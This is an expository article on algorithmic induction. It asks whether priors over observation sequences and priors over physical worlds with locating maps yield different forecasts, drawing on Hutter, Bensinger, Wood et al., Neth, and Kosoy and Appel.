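# Do phenomenalist and physicalist priors differ in prediction or only in values?

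## What are phenomenalist and physicalist priors?

To learn from experience, a reasoner must start out treating some possibilities as more likely than others. These starting probabilities are called a prior. A phenomenalist prior assigns probabilities directly to sequences of the reasoner's own observations, meaning what it will see, hear or read off its instruments. A physicalist prior assigns probabilities to whole worlds, including their contents and laws, and adds rules for locating the reasoner in each world and working out what it observes there.

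A forecaster with a phenomenalist prior predicts tomorrow's thermometer reading from the list of past readings alone. One with a physicalist prior models the atmosphere and works out what the thermometer on a particular roof would show. Both assign probabilities to the same reading. The question is whether the choice of prior ever changes a forecast, or changes only what a reasoner believes about things it never observes and what it tries to bring about.

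The names come from two philosophical doctrines. Phenomenalism holds that physical objects are only patterns of actual and possible experience, and physicalism holds that everything is physical. Applied to priors, the names describe only how a reasoner writes down its hypotheses and imply neither doctrine. A physicalist can use a phenomenalist prior, just as an atmospheric scientist can extrapolate from a series of readings without doubting that the atmosphere exists.

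### Updating and prediction

A reasoner's observation sequence is the ordered string of everything it observes, which theorists usually code as bits (0s and 1s). For example, a reasoner might receive bits from a sealed box and assign prior probability 0.9 to the hypothesis that the box tosses a fair coin for each bit, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that it always prints 1. The first three bits are 111, which has probability 1/8 under the coin hypothesis and 1 under the other. To update, the reasoner multiplies each prior by the corresponding probability, getting 0.1125 and 0.1, then rescales the results to sum to one. The coin hypothesis now has a probability of about 0.53, and the constant hypothesis about 0.47. The reasoner weights each hypothesis's prediction by these probabilities and expects another 1 with a probability of about 0.74.

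Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, writes the general case as a weighted sum, ξ(x) = Σ w(ν)·ν(x). Here x is the string so far, ν runs over the hypotheses, ν(x) is the probability that hypothesis ν gives to x, and w(ν) is the prior weight of ν. The probability that symbol *a* comes next is ξ(x*a*)/ξ(x). In the example, this is 0.15625/0.2125, or 0.74 as before. The reasoner never has to choose one hypothesis, and two reasoners with quite different lists of hypotheses will make the same forecasts if their sums agree.

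No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least w(ν)·ν(x) for every hypothesis ν on the list. Hutter calls this property dominance. One prior dominates another if it gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. For example, the reasoner with the sealed box gives every string at least a tenth of the probability that the constant-box hypothesis gives it.

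Nothing so far determines the values 0.9 and 0.1. According to *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), the Bayesian establishment holds that rationality requires degrees of belief to be consistent with each other and to change by updating, but leaves their starting values open.

### Description length and the Solomonoff prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to fill that gap by favoring simpler hypotheses. The measure of simplicity is description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a thing. Hutter's example is a string of one million ones, which a few words can describe; a typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. A hypothesis with description length K gets a prior weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight and ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

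The Solomonoff prior applies this to observation sequences. Imagine a universal machine, one that can run any program, and feed it coin tosses as its input. The prior probability of x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where p runs over the inputs that are just long enough to make the output begin with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Suppose the reasoner has seen 0101010101. One program repeats 01 for ever. Another prints 01 five times and then only 1s, and suppose that it needs twelve more bits to specify the switch. Both fit the past perfectly. The switching program carries 1/4,096 of the weight of the repeating one, so if these were the only two candidates the reasoner would expect 0 next with near certainty.

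Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing another. Their share of the probability goes to no continuation, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x). For example, if M(x) is 0.10, M(x0) is 0.06 and M(x1) is 0.03, a tenth of the probability of x goes to neither continuation. Hutter calls an assignment that permits such a shortfall a semimeasure, and the shortfall is its missing mass.

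Two well-known weaknesses of the construction are that no computer can calculate M exactly and that M's values depend on the choice of universal machine. Switching machines changes every description length by at most a fixed constant, but Sterkenburg points out that this constant can be arbitrarily large and that two versions of the prior can make different predictions.

The Solomonoff prior is phenomenalist in form, since it ranges over strings of observations and leaves open what produces them. Markus Müller's *Law without law* (2017) comes close to making phenomenalism a doctrine, though one can use the prior without accepting his view. His single postulate is that Solomonoff induction correctly predicts future observations. He does not assume an objective world, but argues that observers will still find that things look as if there were one, with simple probabilistic laws.

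### Worlds, locating maps and bridges

A physicalist prior also needs a locating map, a rule that takes a world, finds the observer in it and outputs the observation sequence. Even a complete description of a world does not by itself predict what anyone will observe, because it does not specify which part of the world is the observer or which physical states count as which observations. Hutter calls the locating step "observer localization". For the thermometer, the map picks out a roof and reads off a number.

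Given probabilities for worlds W and for locating maps L, a reasoner can add up everything that leads to the same observations:

P(x) = Σ P(W)·P(L given W)·[the probability that L, applied to W, outputs a sequence beginning with x].

The result is the induced prior. It assigns probabilities to observation sequences, and the worlds no longer appear in it.

A reasoner will rarely be sure which locating map is correct. Rob Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013) uses the term "bridge hypothesis" for an uncertain, revisable belief about how experiences correspond to physical states. Bensinger thinks reasoners need such beliefs because a theory of the world describes atoms or quantum fields, while an experience comes in a native format such as "red here, green there". Until something connects the two, no experience can count for or against the theory. The connection should be revisable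 rather than hard-wired as an axiom, because the designers of an artificial reasoner are not certain how its perceptions arise from its hardware, and the hardware may change. Bensinger also applies the idea to evidence that doesn't come from the senses, such as a machine's record of how much memory it is using, which is also evidence about what sort of world contains it.

### Cai's two hypotheses

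Bensinger's worked example is an imaginary reasoner named Cai, whose whole experience consists of coloured patches, four at a time, in cyan (C), magenta (M) and yellow (Y). So far it has seen

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY

and it wants to predict the next four. Cai supposes that it is the black middle tile of a 3-by-3 grid in which every tile is black, white or grey and changes by fixed local laws. Tiles affect each other only across edges, never diagonally, so Cai can sense only the four tiles that touch it. It takes each group of four colours to show the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order. The corners it can only infer.

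Two hypotheses fit the record.

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow, grey looks magenta | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan |
| Physics | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but a white tile between a white and a grey one turns black; a black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades; nothing else changes |
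| Top row now | White, white, grey | Grey, white, grey |
| Middle row now | White, Cai, white | White, Cai, white |
| Bottom row now | All black | All black |
| Next colours | CYCM | CMCM |

Hypothesis A has a simpler bridge than Hypothesis B but more complex physics. The cyan patch in the third group illustrates this trade-off. Under A, the northern tile turned black at that moment, which needs a special law. Under B, the tile turned grey, as the one general law requires, and an oddity of Cai's perception made the grey look cyan.

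Bensinger notes that the two hypotheses make different predictions, which one can check by applying the rules by hand. The southern tile stays black under both, so the first patch is cyan. To the east, the grey tile in the upper right corner swaps with the white tile below it, so the last patch turns magenta under both. The northern tile turns black under A and grey under B, but Cai sees cyan in either case. Only the western patch differs. Under B, the upper left corner is grey, so it swaps with the white tile to Cai's west, which then looks magenta. Under A, that corner is white, the western tile doesn't change, and Cai sees yellow. A corner that Cai cannot observe therefore affects what it observes next, and the western patch alone will rule out at least one of the hypotheses.

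Until the patch arrives, Cai's forecast depends on the weights it gives A and B. Bensinger gives no bit counts, but suppose that B, including both its physics and its bridge, is three bits shorter than A. Then B gets eight times the weight of A, and if Cai considers only these two hypotheses, it assigns probability 8/9 to magenta in the west. A phenomenalist reasoner could assign the same probabilities, 8/9 and 1/9, to the two colour strings without referring to tiles.

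The complexity penalty has to cover both the physical hypothesis and the bridge. If complicated bridges carry no penalty, Bensinger warns, Cai could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some complex experience. If bridges must be as simple as possible, however complex the rest of the hypothesis becomes, Cai will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own mental states. The bridge may be long for realistic physics. Vanessa Kosoy argues in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) that translating a quantum wavefunction into a camera's pixel values adds considerably to a hypothesis's description length.

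### What two reasoners can disagree about

Cai predicts a different next observation under A than under B. Evidence can settle this kind of disagreement, and here the next observation will settle it.

Suppose two reasoners both accept B, but one of them adds a tenth tile that never touches any of the others. They will always predict the same colours, because they disagree only about the unobserved world. Simplicity may still favour the grid without the extra tile, but that judgement comes from the prior, and nothing Cai sees can confirm it.

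Two reasoners can also disagree about what is worth bringing about even when their beliefs are the same. Suppose both accept B in every detail, including the tiles and the colours. One wants to see cyan to the north, and the other wants the northern tile to be black. When the northern tile turns grey, it looks cyan, so only the first reasoner gets what it wants. The two differ in their utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome. An agent tries to maximise the expected value of that number.

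Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) write in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that, from a purely utilitarian point of view, only the ability to make effective decisions matters, and hence only predictions, not the models behind them. This would make much of the distinction between the two priors unimportant. They count unknown past events that come to light later as "future observations". Their position seems right for the reasoner who wants to see cyan, but less obviously so for the one who wants a black tile, since a forecast of the colours it will see does not by itself tell it whether the tile is black or grey.

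### How the question arose

The question grew out of a discussion on the web forum LessWrong in 2013 and 2014, where Bensinger wrote up a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky had first sketched on Facebook. They called it naturalized induction. Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* defines this as the task of building a method of prediction that treats the reasoner itself, its data and its hypotheses as part of the physical world it reasons about. A reader replied under *Building Phenomenological Bridges* that Cai, the post's example AI, could write each of its hypotheses as a program with or without an explicit bridge and get identical predictions in all circumstances. The reader concluded that the choice was a matter of efficiency and not a claim about the world.

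The question is whether a reasoner who has summed its worlds and locating maps into an induced prior still disagrees about the next observation with a reasoner who started from observations. An induced prior is itself a set of probabilities over observation sequences, so for every physicalist reasoner there is a possible phenomenalist reasoner whose forecasts match its own exactly. The reader's reply is correct to that extent. But someone who weighs observation sequences by their simplicity may not arrive at the same probabilities as someone who weighs worlds and locating maps by theirs. It is also unclear how to carry out the sum when a world contains several copies of the reasoner, or when it stops containing the reasoner at all, as in the "anvil problem" of a machine that cannot foresee its own destruction.

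## When does a prior over worlds give the same forecasts as a prior over observations?

A phenomenalist who copies the prior over observations induced by a physicalist's prior will make the same forecasts as the physicalist. Less obviously, the two will also reach the same forecasts independently, up to constant factors, if the phenomenalist favours simple observation sequences and the physicalist favours simple worlds and simple locating maps. This holds provided that a program can generate the physicalist's worlds and that nothing restricts the physicalist's locating maps.

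### Hutter's complete theory of everything

Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, sets out the physicalist's side formally. He treats a physical theory as a program q for a universal machine, which he writes as UTM (universal Turing machine). Running q prints a string u that encodes the whole history of the universe, like the data file of a high-resolution 3D film that starts at the big bang. A second program, s, reads u and prints what one observer sees. To avoid disputes about human minds, Hutter takes as his observer a video camera, which might be fixed to the Earth or sit on a robot. The camera's record is

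o = UTM(s, UTM(q)).

The program s is a locating map that specifies the camera's position, orientation and the limits of what it can register. Hutter calls q alone a theory of everything and the pair (q, s) a complete theory of everything. The complete theory is subjective only in that s belongs to one observer.

His example of why q is not enough is a universe he calls "All-a-Carte", which consists of the natural numbers written in binary (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on) and joined into one endless string, 11011100101... A very short program prints this string, and every finite string occurs in it somewhere, including a full description of our own universe. But the theory predicts nothing, because every possible continuation of the past also occurs somewhere. An observer who knew their position could use the string to make predictions. Someone at the centre of 001011011, for example, would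 see 0010 to the left and 1011 to the right. However, our universe u appears in the list as the number u, so s needs as many bits to give its position as q would have needed to state u directly.

Hutter therefore selects the pair of programs with the smallest Length(q) + Length(s) among those that reproduce all the observations so far, and runs it further to obtain a forecast. All-a-Carte has a very short q but an extremely long s, so it is not selected.

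In an ordinary large universe, specifying the observer's location adds very little to the program's length. Hutter estimates that roughly 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so picking out the Sun from a list ordered by date of formation takes about 75 bits. Picking out Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one human among seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111 bits. He guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that. Even the shorter version comes to 16,000 bits, so the observer's location adds less than one per cent.

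The rule also trades complexity in q against complexity in s, as Cai had to do with its physics and its bridge. A heliocentric model has a simpler q than a geocentric one, but its s must convert orbits around the Sun into positions in the Earth's sky. If both models fit the astronomical tables perfectly, the rule favors the heliocentric model only if it saves more bits in q than it adds in s.

For worlds or observers that involve chance, Hutter replaces the two programs with probabilities. Q(u) is the probability of world u, and S(o|u) is the probability of observing o in that world. Together they give

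P(o) = Σ S(o|u)·Q(u),

where the sum runs over all worlds u. This is an induced prior, with any uncertainty about the locating map folded into S. Hutter charges such a theory Length(Q) + Length(S) + |log₂ P(o)|. The last term is the number of bits it takes to record whatever the theory left to chance. Suppose that the observations are the first t binary digits of π. A theory of fair coin tosses has very short programs but pays t bits for the digits. A theory that computes π has a longer program and pays nothing for the digits, so it wins once t is large enough.

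Hutter's selection rule keeps a single pair, whereas a Bayesian reasoner keeps them all. He notes a reason to prefer the second policy. Besides the programs equivalent to the shortest one, there can be nearly as many others with totally different predictions, so relying on the shortest program alone can go wrong in theory. Weighting every consistent theory by its length avoids the problem. Applied to pairs, the weighting gives

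P(x) = Σ 2^(−Length(q)−Length(s)),

where the sum runs over the pairs that are just long enough to make the output begin with x. This is the physicalist's analogue of the Solomonoff prior M. It is the chance that the two-stage machine prints x first if coin tosses supply the bits of both programs.

### Two worlds and two maps

To illustrate the sum, suppose there are two possible worlds, 0101... and 00110011..., each an endless row of cells. The locating map starts reading at cell 1 or cell 2, and each combination of world and starting cell has probability 1/4.

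| World | Reading starts at | Observation sequence | First bit | Second bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0101... | cell 1 | 0101... | 0 | 1 |
| 0101... | cell 2 | 1010... | 1 | 0 |
| 00110011... | cell 1 | 00110011... | 0 | 0 |
| 00110011... | cell 2 | 01100110... | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the reasoner observes a 0. That eliminates the second row and leaves three equally probable rows, two of which have a 1 next, so the physicalist's probability for a 1 is 2/3. A phenomenalist who starts with the four observation sequences at 1/4 each, and knows nothing about the cells, eliminates the same row and also arrives at 2/3. They also agree on the observation after that, since both give even odds after 01 and are certain of a 1 after 00.

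In this case the phenomenalist has copied the physicalist's list. A phenomenalist who weighted sequences by their own simplicity might have given 0101... more weight than 01100110..., and would have included infinitely many sequences missing from the table. The general argument has to show that independently chosen weights cannot differ too much.

### Dominance in both directions

The first half of the argument turns a pair of programs into one. Take any world program q and observer program s, and put a short fixed instruction in front of them: run s, and whenever it needs a bit of the world that q has not yet printed, run q until it prints that bit. The result is a single program that prints observations. A phenomenalist already has it on the list, since the Solomonoff prior covers every program that generates observations. If the instruction takes *a* bits, the combined program is *a* bits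 longer than the pair, so it has 2^(−a) times the pair's weight. The same holds for every pair, and therefore for the sum:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−a)·P(x) for every x.

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, give the general result behind this step. They write M as a weighted sum over all machines that print bits in order and never revise them. Each machine's weight is 2^(−k), where k is the length of the code that tells the universal machine to imitate it. The machine that runs s on the output of q is one of these, and the length of its code is the constant *a*. M dominates every semimeasure that a program can approximate with ever better lower estimates. The physicalist can therefore weigh worlds by something other than description length, as long as a program can approximate the induced prior in this way.

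The second half runs in the opposite direction. Some of the physicalist's worlds may consist of an observation tape and nothing else, and a locating map that copies the tape then outputs the observation sequence. If the copying map takes *b* bits, these worlds alone contribute 2^(−b)·M(x) to the induced prior, so

P(x) ≥ 2^(−b)·M(x) for every x.

A physicalist might object that a bare tape is not a world. Excluding such worlds changes little if the locating maps can be arbitrary programs, because for every program that generates observations, some map ignores the world and runs that program. Pairing a world with such a map resembles the apricot universe that Bensinger warned about, in which the bridge alone accounts for the observations. A penalty on complicated maps keeps these pairs from getting most of the weight, but it leaves them some, which is all that dominance requires. The constant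 *b* is then the length of the instruction to ignore the world.

When the maps are this unrestricted, the two priors are even closer. Wood and colleagues prove that any weighted sum over all the semimeasures that programs can approximate from below is exactly the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine, provided the weights are positive and can also be approximated from below. The induced prior is such a sum, because the copying map brings in every semimeasure that M contains. A physicalist of this kind therefore makes exactly the same forecasts as a phenomenalist who picked a different universal machine, one whose programs come in two parts. The constants *a* and *b* are the overhead of translating between the two machines, and the dispute becomes an instance of M's known dependence on the choice of machine.

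Hutter also offers a proof of Ockham's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest theory consistent with the observations, though this result is narrower than the equivalence. He assumes that the reasoner is equally likely to be in the universe of any program up to L bits long, and then lets L grow. A program of l bits has about 2^(L−l) versions within that limit, since one can pad it with bits that it never reads. Simple universes are therefore more probable, even though the sampling is uniform. With L at 20, for example, a 12-bit program has 256 versions and a 15-bit program has 32, so the first universe is eight times as probable as the second.

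For this proof, however, Hutter sets s to the identity, so the observer sees its entire universe. The world and the observation sequence are then the same string, so the two priors are trivially the same. For an observer who sees only part of the universe, one would have to count pairs of programs, and the result would also depend on Hutter's assumption that the observer's location is random.

### Convergence to the true source

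If the two priors dominate each other and the observations come from a computable probability distribution μ, both priors will eventually predict well. Hutter's 2006 paper bounds a prior's total error, measured as the expected sum over all time steps of the squared difference between the prior's forecast and the true probability. This total is at most ln(1/w(μ)), where w(μ) is the weight the prior gives to μ. For the Solomonoff prior M, the bound is K(μ)·ln 2 up to an additive constant, where K(μ) is the description length of μ. The induced prior is at least 2^(−b) times M, so its total error is at most (K(μ) + b)·ln 2, again up to a constant.

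Because the total is finite over infinitely many steps, the differences must approach zero. If μ takes 100 bits to describe, the total is about 69. Each forecast that is off by more than 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to the total, so such errors will happen fewer than 7,000 times on average, however long the sequence. Both priors' forecasts approach the true probabilities, and therefore each other.

For a deterministic source, the bound applies directly to the probability the reasoner gives to the wrong next bit. In the two-world case every sequence has weight 1/4, so these probabilities sum to at most ln 4, about 1.39. If the true sequence is 00110011..., the reasoner gives 1/4 to the wrong first bit, 2/3 to the wrong second bit and 0 to every wrong bit after that, for a total of about 0.92.

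The convergence extends beyond the next bit, as *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) shows using a theorem from Blackwell and Dubins (1962). Because M dominates μ, any event with positive probability under μ also has positive probability under M. The theorem then implies that the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any future event, however distant, shrinks to zero with μ-probability one. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) uses the same theorem to show that two Solomonoff priors built on different machines come to agree. The same reasoning applies to M and P because it requires only dominance.

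The assumption is about the distribution of observations. In Hutter's scheme, it follows from the premises that a program generates the world and that the observer is a computable process inside it. The world can involve chance, as long as a program can compute the probabilities. The reasoner can forecast well without discovering which world it lives in, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will discover this.

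### What dominance leaves open

The two forecasts converge in the long run, but on a single occasion they can differ by a factor of up to 2^(a+b). This is because the ratio M(x)/P(x) always lies between 2^(−a) and 2^b, and the forecast of y after x is M(xy)/M(x) for the phenomenalist and P(xy)/P(x) for the physicalist.

Suppose that *a* is 3 and *b* is 2. M might assign the past x four times the probability that P does, but assign the extended string xy only an eighth of the probability that P does. Both inequalities hold, yet the phenomenalist's forecast for y is 1/32 of the physicalist's, for example 0.025 against 0.8. How far the forecasts can differ in practice depends on the size of *a* and *b*.

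Such disagreements can produce only a limited difference in total loss. Under log loss, a forecaster who gave probability p to what happened incurs a loss of −log₂ p bits. Over a whole sequence x, these losses sum to −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave x. The phenomenalist's total loss can therefore never exceed the physicalist's by more than *a* bits, and the physicalist's can never exceed the phenomenalist's by more than *b*. In the example, the phenomenalist's total was two bits lower before y. If y happens, the phenomenalist loses 5.3 bits and the physicalist 0.3, which makes the phenomenalist's total three bits higher. This is the maximum gap *a* allows, so the gap cannot widen again until it has narrowed. These limits hold for every sequence, whether or not its source is computable.

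A bounded difference in total loss does not guarantee that the forecasts converge. For example, as long as every bit in a sequence so far has been a 1, one forecaster might give the next 1 a probability of 0.6 at odd steps and 0.4 at even steps, while a second does the reverse. After the first 0, both treat all later bits as fair coin tosses. The ratio of the probabilities they give to any string stays between 2/3 and 9/4, so each dominates the other. But if every bit is a 1, their forecasts differ by 0.2 at every step.

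This is consistent with the theorem because both forecasters give probability zero to the endless run of 1s, the one path where they never agree. M and P cannot disagree forever on that run, since a short program prints it and both therefore give it positive probability. They may still fail to converge on other sequences. Sterkenburg's thesis includes a theorem on the non-convergence of different Solomonoff predictors, so the convergence result does need the qualification "with probability one".

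### Conditions that can fail

The first inequality assumes that worlds are computable. Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, describes a universe whose apparently random events follow a hidden list. The nth event is 1 if the nth program in an ordering of all programs halts, and 0 if it runs forever. No ordinary program can print this list, because no program can decide in general whether other programs halt. A machine that can revise its output can produce the list by writing 0 for each program and changing the 0 to 1 if the program halts.

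If a physicalist gives this universe a positive weight and observes the events in order, their total loss stays below a fixed limit, because the hypothesis predicts every event correctly. The Solomonoff prior's probability stays above a positive bound only along sequences that some program prints, so its loss on this sequence grows without limit, and no constant *a* can account for the difference.

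A phenomenalist could respond by adopting a richer prior. Schmidhuber shows that such a prior exists for machines that can revise their output only by moving it up in dictionary order, for example by changing a 0 to a 1, and that it dominates Solomonoff's. But *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* shows that this strategy reaches a limit with approximable priors, which are those where a program's estimates converge to the prior's values but there is no way to tell how close they are. No semimeasure in that class dominates all the measures in it.

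Uncomputable features that the observer never registers are not a problem, because only the induced prior over observations has to be approximable. Continuous space is not a problem in itself either. Hutter encodes a continuous universe of particles as a single string by listing all the points with rational coordinates and writing 1 wherever there is a particle. This encoding does not guarantee that a program can print the string.

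The second inequality can fail if the locating maps are restricted. A physicalist might insist that a map pick out a real sensor in a world with real laws, which excludes both the copying map and the maps that ignore the world. In the two-world case, no permitted pair of world and map then produces 000. A physicalist who saw 000 would have no hypothesis left, and its next forecast would be undefined (zero divided by zero). The physicalist can therefore lose infinitely more bits than the phenomenalist. The first inequality still holds if a program can list the permitted maps, so the phenomenalist loses at most *a* bits more than the physicalist. If the observations do come from a permitted pair, the forecasts still converge.

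Third, the weights may not have a finite sum. Suppose the world is an endless row of cells and the physicalist considers every starting cell equally likely. Infinitely many equal positive weights have an infinite sum, so no such prior exists. Weighting worlds by their number of observers can also give an infinite sum. Weighting cells by description length avoids the problem here, because specifying cell n takes at most about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, and the shortest self-delimiting codes always give weights with a finite sum, but the cells are then no longer equally likely.

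Missing mass causes a milder version of this problem. Wood and colleagues show that after any string of length n, the share missing from a Solomonoff prior is at least a fixed positive multiple of 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the description length of the number n. Rescaling the forecasts removes the missing mass, so that probabilities of 0.6 for a 0 and 0.3 for a 1 become 2/3 and 1/3. But Neth points out that no program can approximate the rescaled prior from below. The argument that M dominates everything approximable from below therefore does not apply to a physicalist who has rescaled. One can instead read the missing mass as the probability that the observations stop, which matters for a reasoner who can die.

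The last condition concerns what the reasoners can compute. Because M is uncomputable, any real phenomenalist or physicalist has to use a computable approximation, and Neth argues that the convergence result does not hold for these approximations. He uses a construction by Hilary Putnam. Given any computable prior, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the prior gives a probability of at most one half. A program can do this, so the sequence is computable, yet the prior gives it a probability of zero. Another computable prior may well give the same sequence a positive probability.

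The recipe can produce an endless run of 0s for a forecaster who always expects fair coin tosses. Suppose a second forecaster gives probability 0.1 to a world that shows only 0s and 0.9 to the fair coin. If the 0s keep coming, the second forecaster becomes nearly certain that the next digit will be 0, while the first still gives it probability one half. Neth cites a 2018 result by Nielsen and Stewart that generalises this. If one prior gives positive probability to something that the other rules out, it must also give positive probability to shared evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

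This affects two phenomenalists as much as a phenomenalist and a physicalist, so it is not an objection to either form of prior. But it means that the equivalence is a theorem about idealised reasoners. Requiring all approximations to rule out the same sequences would guarantee agreement between real reasoners, but Neth objects that this builds in assumptions about the world that go beyond computability.

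### Why forecasts do not determine the worlds

Even when the two priors give the same forecasts, the forecasts don't determine the prior over worlds, because the induced prior over observations is a sum over worlds, and different priors over worlds can give the same sum.

The two-world case already has this feature. Consider a second physicalist who believes in four worlds, 0101..., 1010..., 00110011... and 01100110..., each with probability 1/4, and who always starts reading at cell 1. The two physicalists have the same induced prior. Suppose both then observe a 1. The first concludes that the world is 0101..., that its reading began at cell 2, and that cell 1 contains a 0 it will never see. The second concludes that the world is 1010... and that cell 1 contains the 1 it has just seen. Both are certain about what cell 1 contains, and they disagree, but their forecasts will always be identical.

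Under some rules for setting the weights, how the weight is spread over the pairs can affect the forecasts. Hutter (2006) considers an observer who draws objects and records whether each is black. If every proportion of black objects is equally likely at the outset, the first object is black with probability 1/2. If the observer instead distinguishes black, white and coloured objects, and every mixture of the three is equally likely, the probability of black falls to 1/3. A rule of indifference therefore gives different forecasts when someone describes the same situation in finer detail.

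Weights based on description length are more stable. Hutter proves that if a simple program maps detailed hypotheses to coarser ones, the total weight of the detailed hypotheses behind each coarse one equals the coarse one's own simplicity weight, up to a constant factor. He also notes that many different sets of detailed weights add up to the same coarse weights. For the physicalist, a world with its locating map is the detailed hypothesis and an observation process is the coarse one. So two physicalists can assign quite different probabilities to worlds and still have the same induced prior.

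Hutter's treatment of the multiverse gives a large-scale example of two different theories that predict the same observations. A short program can generate all computable universes by alternating among all possible programs. In any complete theory (q, s), this universal program can replace q, and q can move into the observer's part, which uses it to find the universe that q generates and then applies s. The new theory yields exactly the same observations and is longer only by a constant, but in it all computable universes exist instead of just one. Hutter concludes that there is no hard distinction between a universe and a multiverse.

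If the constant is ten bits, a physicalist will favour the single universe by 1,024 to 1. Each observation has the same probability under both theories, so no amount of evidence will change those odds.

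## Can the two priors disagree before much evidence is in?

The two priors can disagree, sometimes by a great deal. The constants *a* and *b* limit how far their forecasts can differ, but a constant of 1,000 bits still allows a factor of 2^1000. The most likely source of such a large gap is the bridge from physical states to observations. A phenomenalist who believes in physics needs bits to specify this bridge. A physicalist may or may not need them, depending on the rule for weighting locating maps.

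### What the bridge costs

Suppose a phenomenalist's program uses real physics to predict a camera's pixel values. The laws may be short, but the rest of the program probably isn't. Hutter's 111 bits pick one human out of a series of lists, which presupposes a way to recognise stars, planets and humans in a description of particles and fields. The program has to include that recognition method and a way to translate the sensor's state into bits. For an agent that acts, it also has to translate output signals into movements.

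In an April 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy calls this translation "something monstrous" compared with the elegant equations that physicists look for. She and Alexander Appel write in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that the translation probably takes more bits than the laws of physics do. They give no bit counts, so this is a guess, though a reasonable one. The translation's length also makes them suspicious of the phenomenalist prior itself, because the usual reason for favouring short programs is that the world follows simple laws, but the program a phenomenalist needs to find is not simple.

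Hypotheses stated directly in terms of the inputs need no bridge. "Each pixel usually keeps its last value" takes few bits and predicts a still scene quite well. Rules like this will have most of the probability early on, even if a physical hypothesis would predict better. Kosoy and Appel add that a bridge to a random clump of dust in space takes about as many bits as a bridge to a robot. A robot with a phenomenalist prior therefore starts out thinking it is about as likely to be the dust as the robot, and needs a lot of data to sort out the possibilities.

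### The problem of privilege

Suppose someone throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel goes black. Kosoy asks how the AI should rate the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and then the fine-structure constant (the number that sets the strength of electromagnetism) changes. A physicist would dismiss this at once, but a phenomenalist can get it by adding a brief clause to the ordinary hypothesis, because "all pixels black" has a very short description in terms of the inputs. The same goes for any frame of a single colour. Kosoy and her collaborators call this the problem of privilege, because such hypotheses give the reasoner's own input channel a special role in the laws of nature.

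If the clause takes 20 bits, the strange hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary one. Both predict the same inputs until the first blackout, so normal footage doesn't change that ratio. A physicalist whose hypotheses are about matter would have to specify which matter triggers the change, and a camera is a complicated object with no special place in physics. If describing it takes another 1,000 bits, the strange hypothesis has 2^(−1020) of the ordinary one's weight.

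One in a million is not much, and a single uneventful blackout refutes the hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel make the stronger claim that phenomenalist agents would be highly uncertain about what follows such events. That requires the clauses to be very short or very numerous. Many odd continuations are possible after a blackout, and their weights add up. If together they have 1/32 of the ordinary hypothesis's weight, the reasoner expects something odd with a probability of about 3 per cent. The number of bits a clause takes depends on the choice of universal machine, so the argument establishes the direction of the bias more firmly than its size.

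### A kilobyte of mistakes

Kosoy and Appel themselves raise the obvious reply that, even if the bridge takes a considerable chunk of data, Solomonoff induction needs to make only "a kilobyte worth of predictive mistakes" to do as well as any thousand-bit predictor. The limit is lower than a kilobyte, since 1,000 bits of description add at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, to the total log loss.

Evidence offsets a penalty faster when the hypotheses' predictions differ more often. A 100-bit penalty means starting odds of about 10³⁰ to 1 against the physical hypothesis, and a 1,000-bit penalty means about 10³⁰¹ to 1. Each bit of evidence for the physical hypothesis doubles its odds. The table shows roughly how many observations it takes to reach even odds if the physical hypothesis is correct.

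| How the rival differs from the physical hypothesis | Evidence per observation | 100-bit penalty | 1,000-bit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| It treats every bit as a coin toss; physics predicts every bit correctly | 1 bit | 100 | 1,000 |
| It gives 0.9 to events that physics gives 0.99 | 0.1 bits on average | 970 | 9,700 |
| It matches physics except on every thousandth bit, which it treats as a coin toss | 0.001 bits on average | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
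| It matches physics until one particular event | None before the event | Not before the event | Not before the event |

Seven more bits of evidence then bring the odds to 128 to 1 in favour of physics. The retort works well against the first three kinds of rival. Even in the third row, a camera delivering a million bits a second would overcome the 1,000-bit penalty in about a second.

Part of Kosoy and Appel's answer concerns practical algorithms, whose learning time can grow faster than the description length. They cite a bound by Russo and Van Roy for Thompson sampling, a method that chooses actions by drawing one hypothesis at a time from its current beliefs. The bound on learning time grows with the square of the initial uncertainty in bits, so ten times the uncertainty makes it a hundred times as long. Learning time grows even faster for an agent that has to guess a password. Going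 from four digits to eight doubles the description length but raises the number of possible passwords from ten thousand to a hundred million. This example is about action, however, and a forecaster that only watched the guesses would predict failure each time and nearly always be right.

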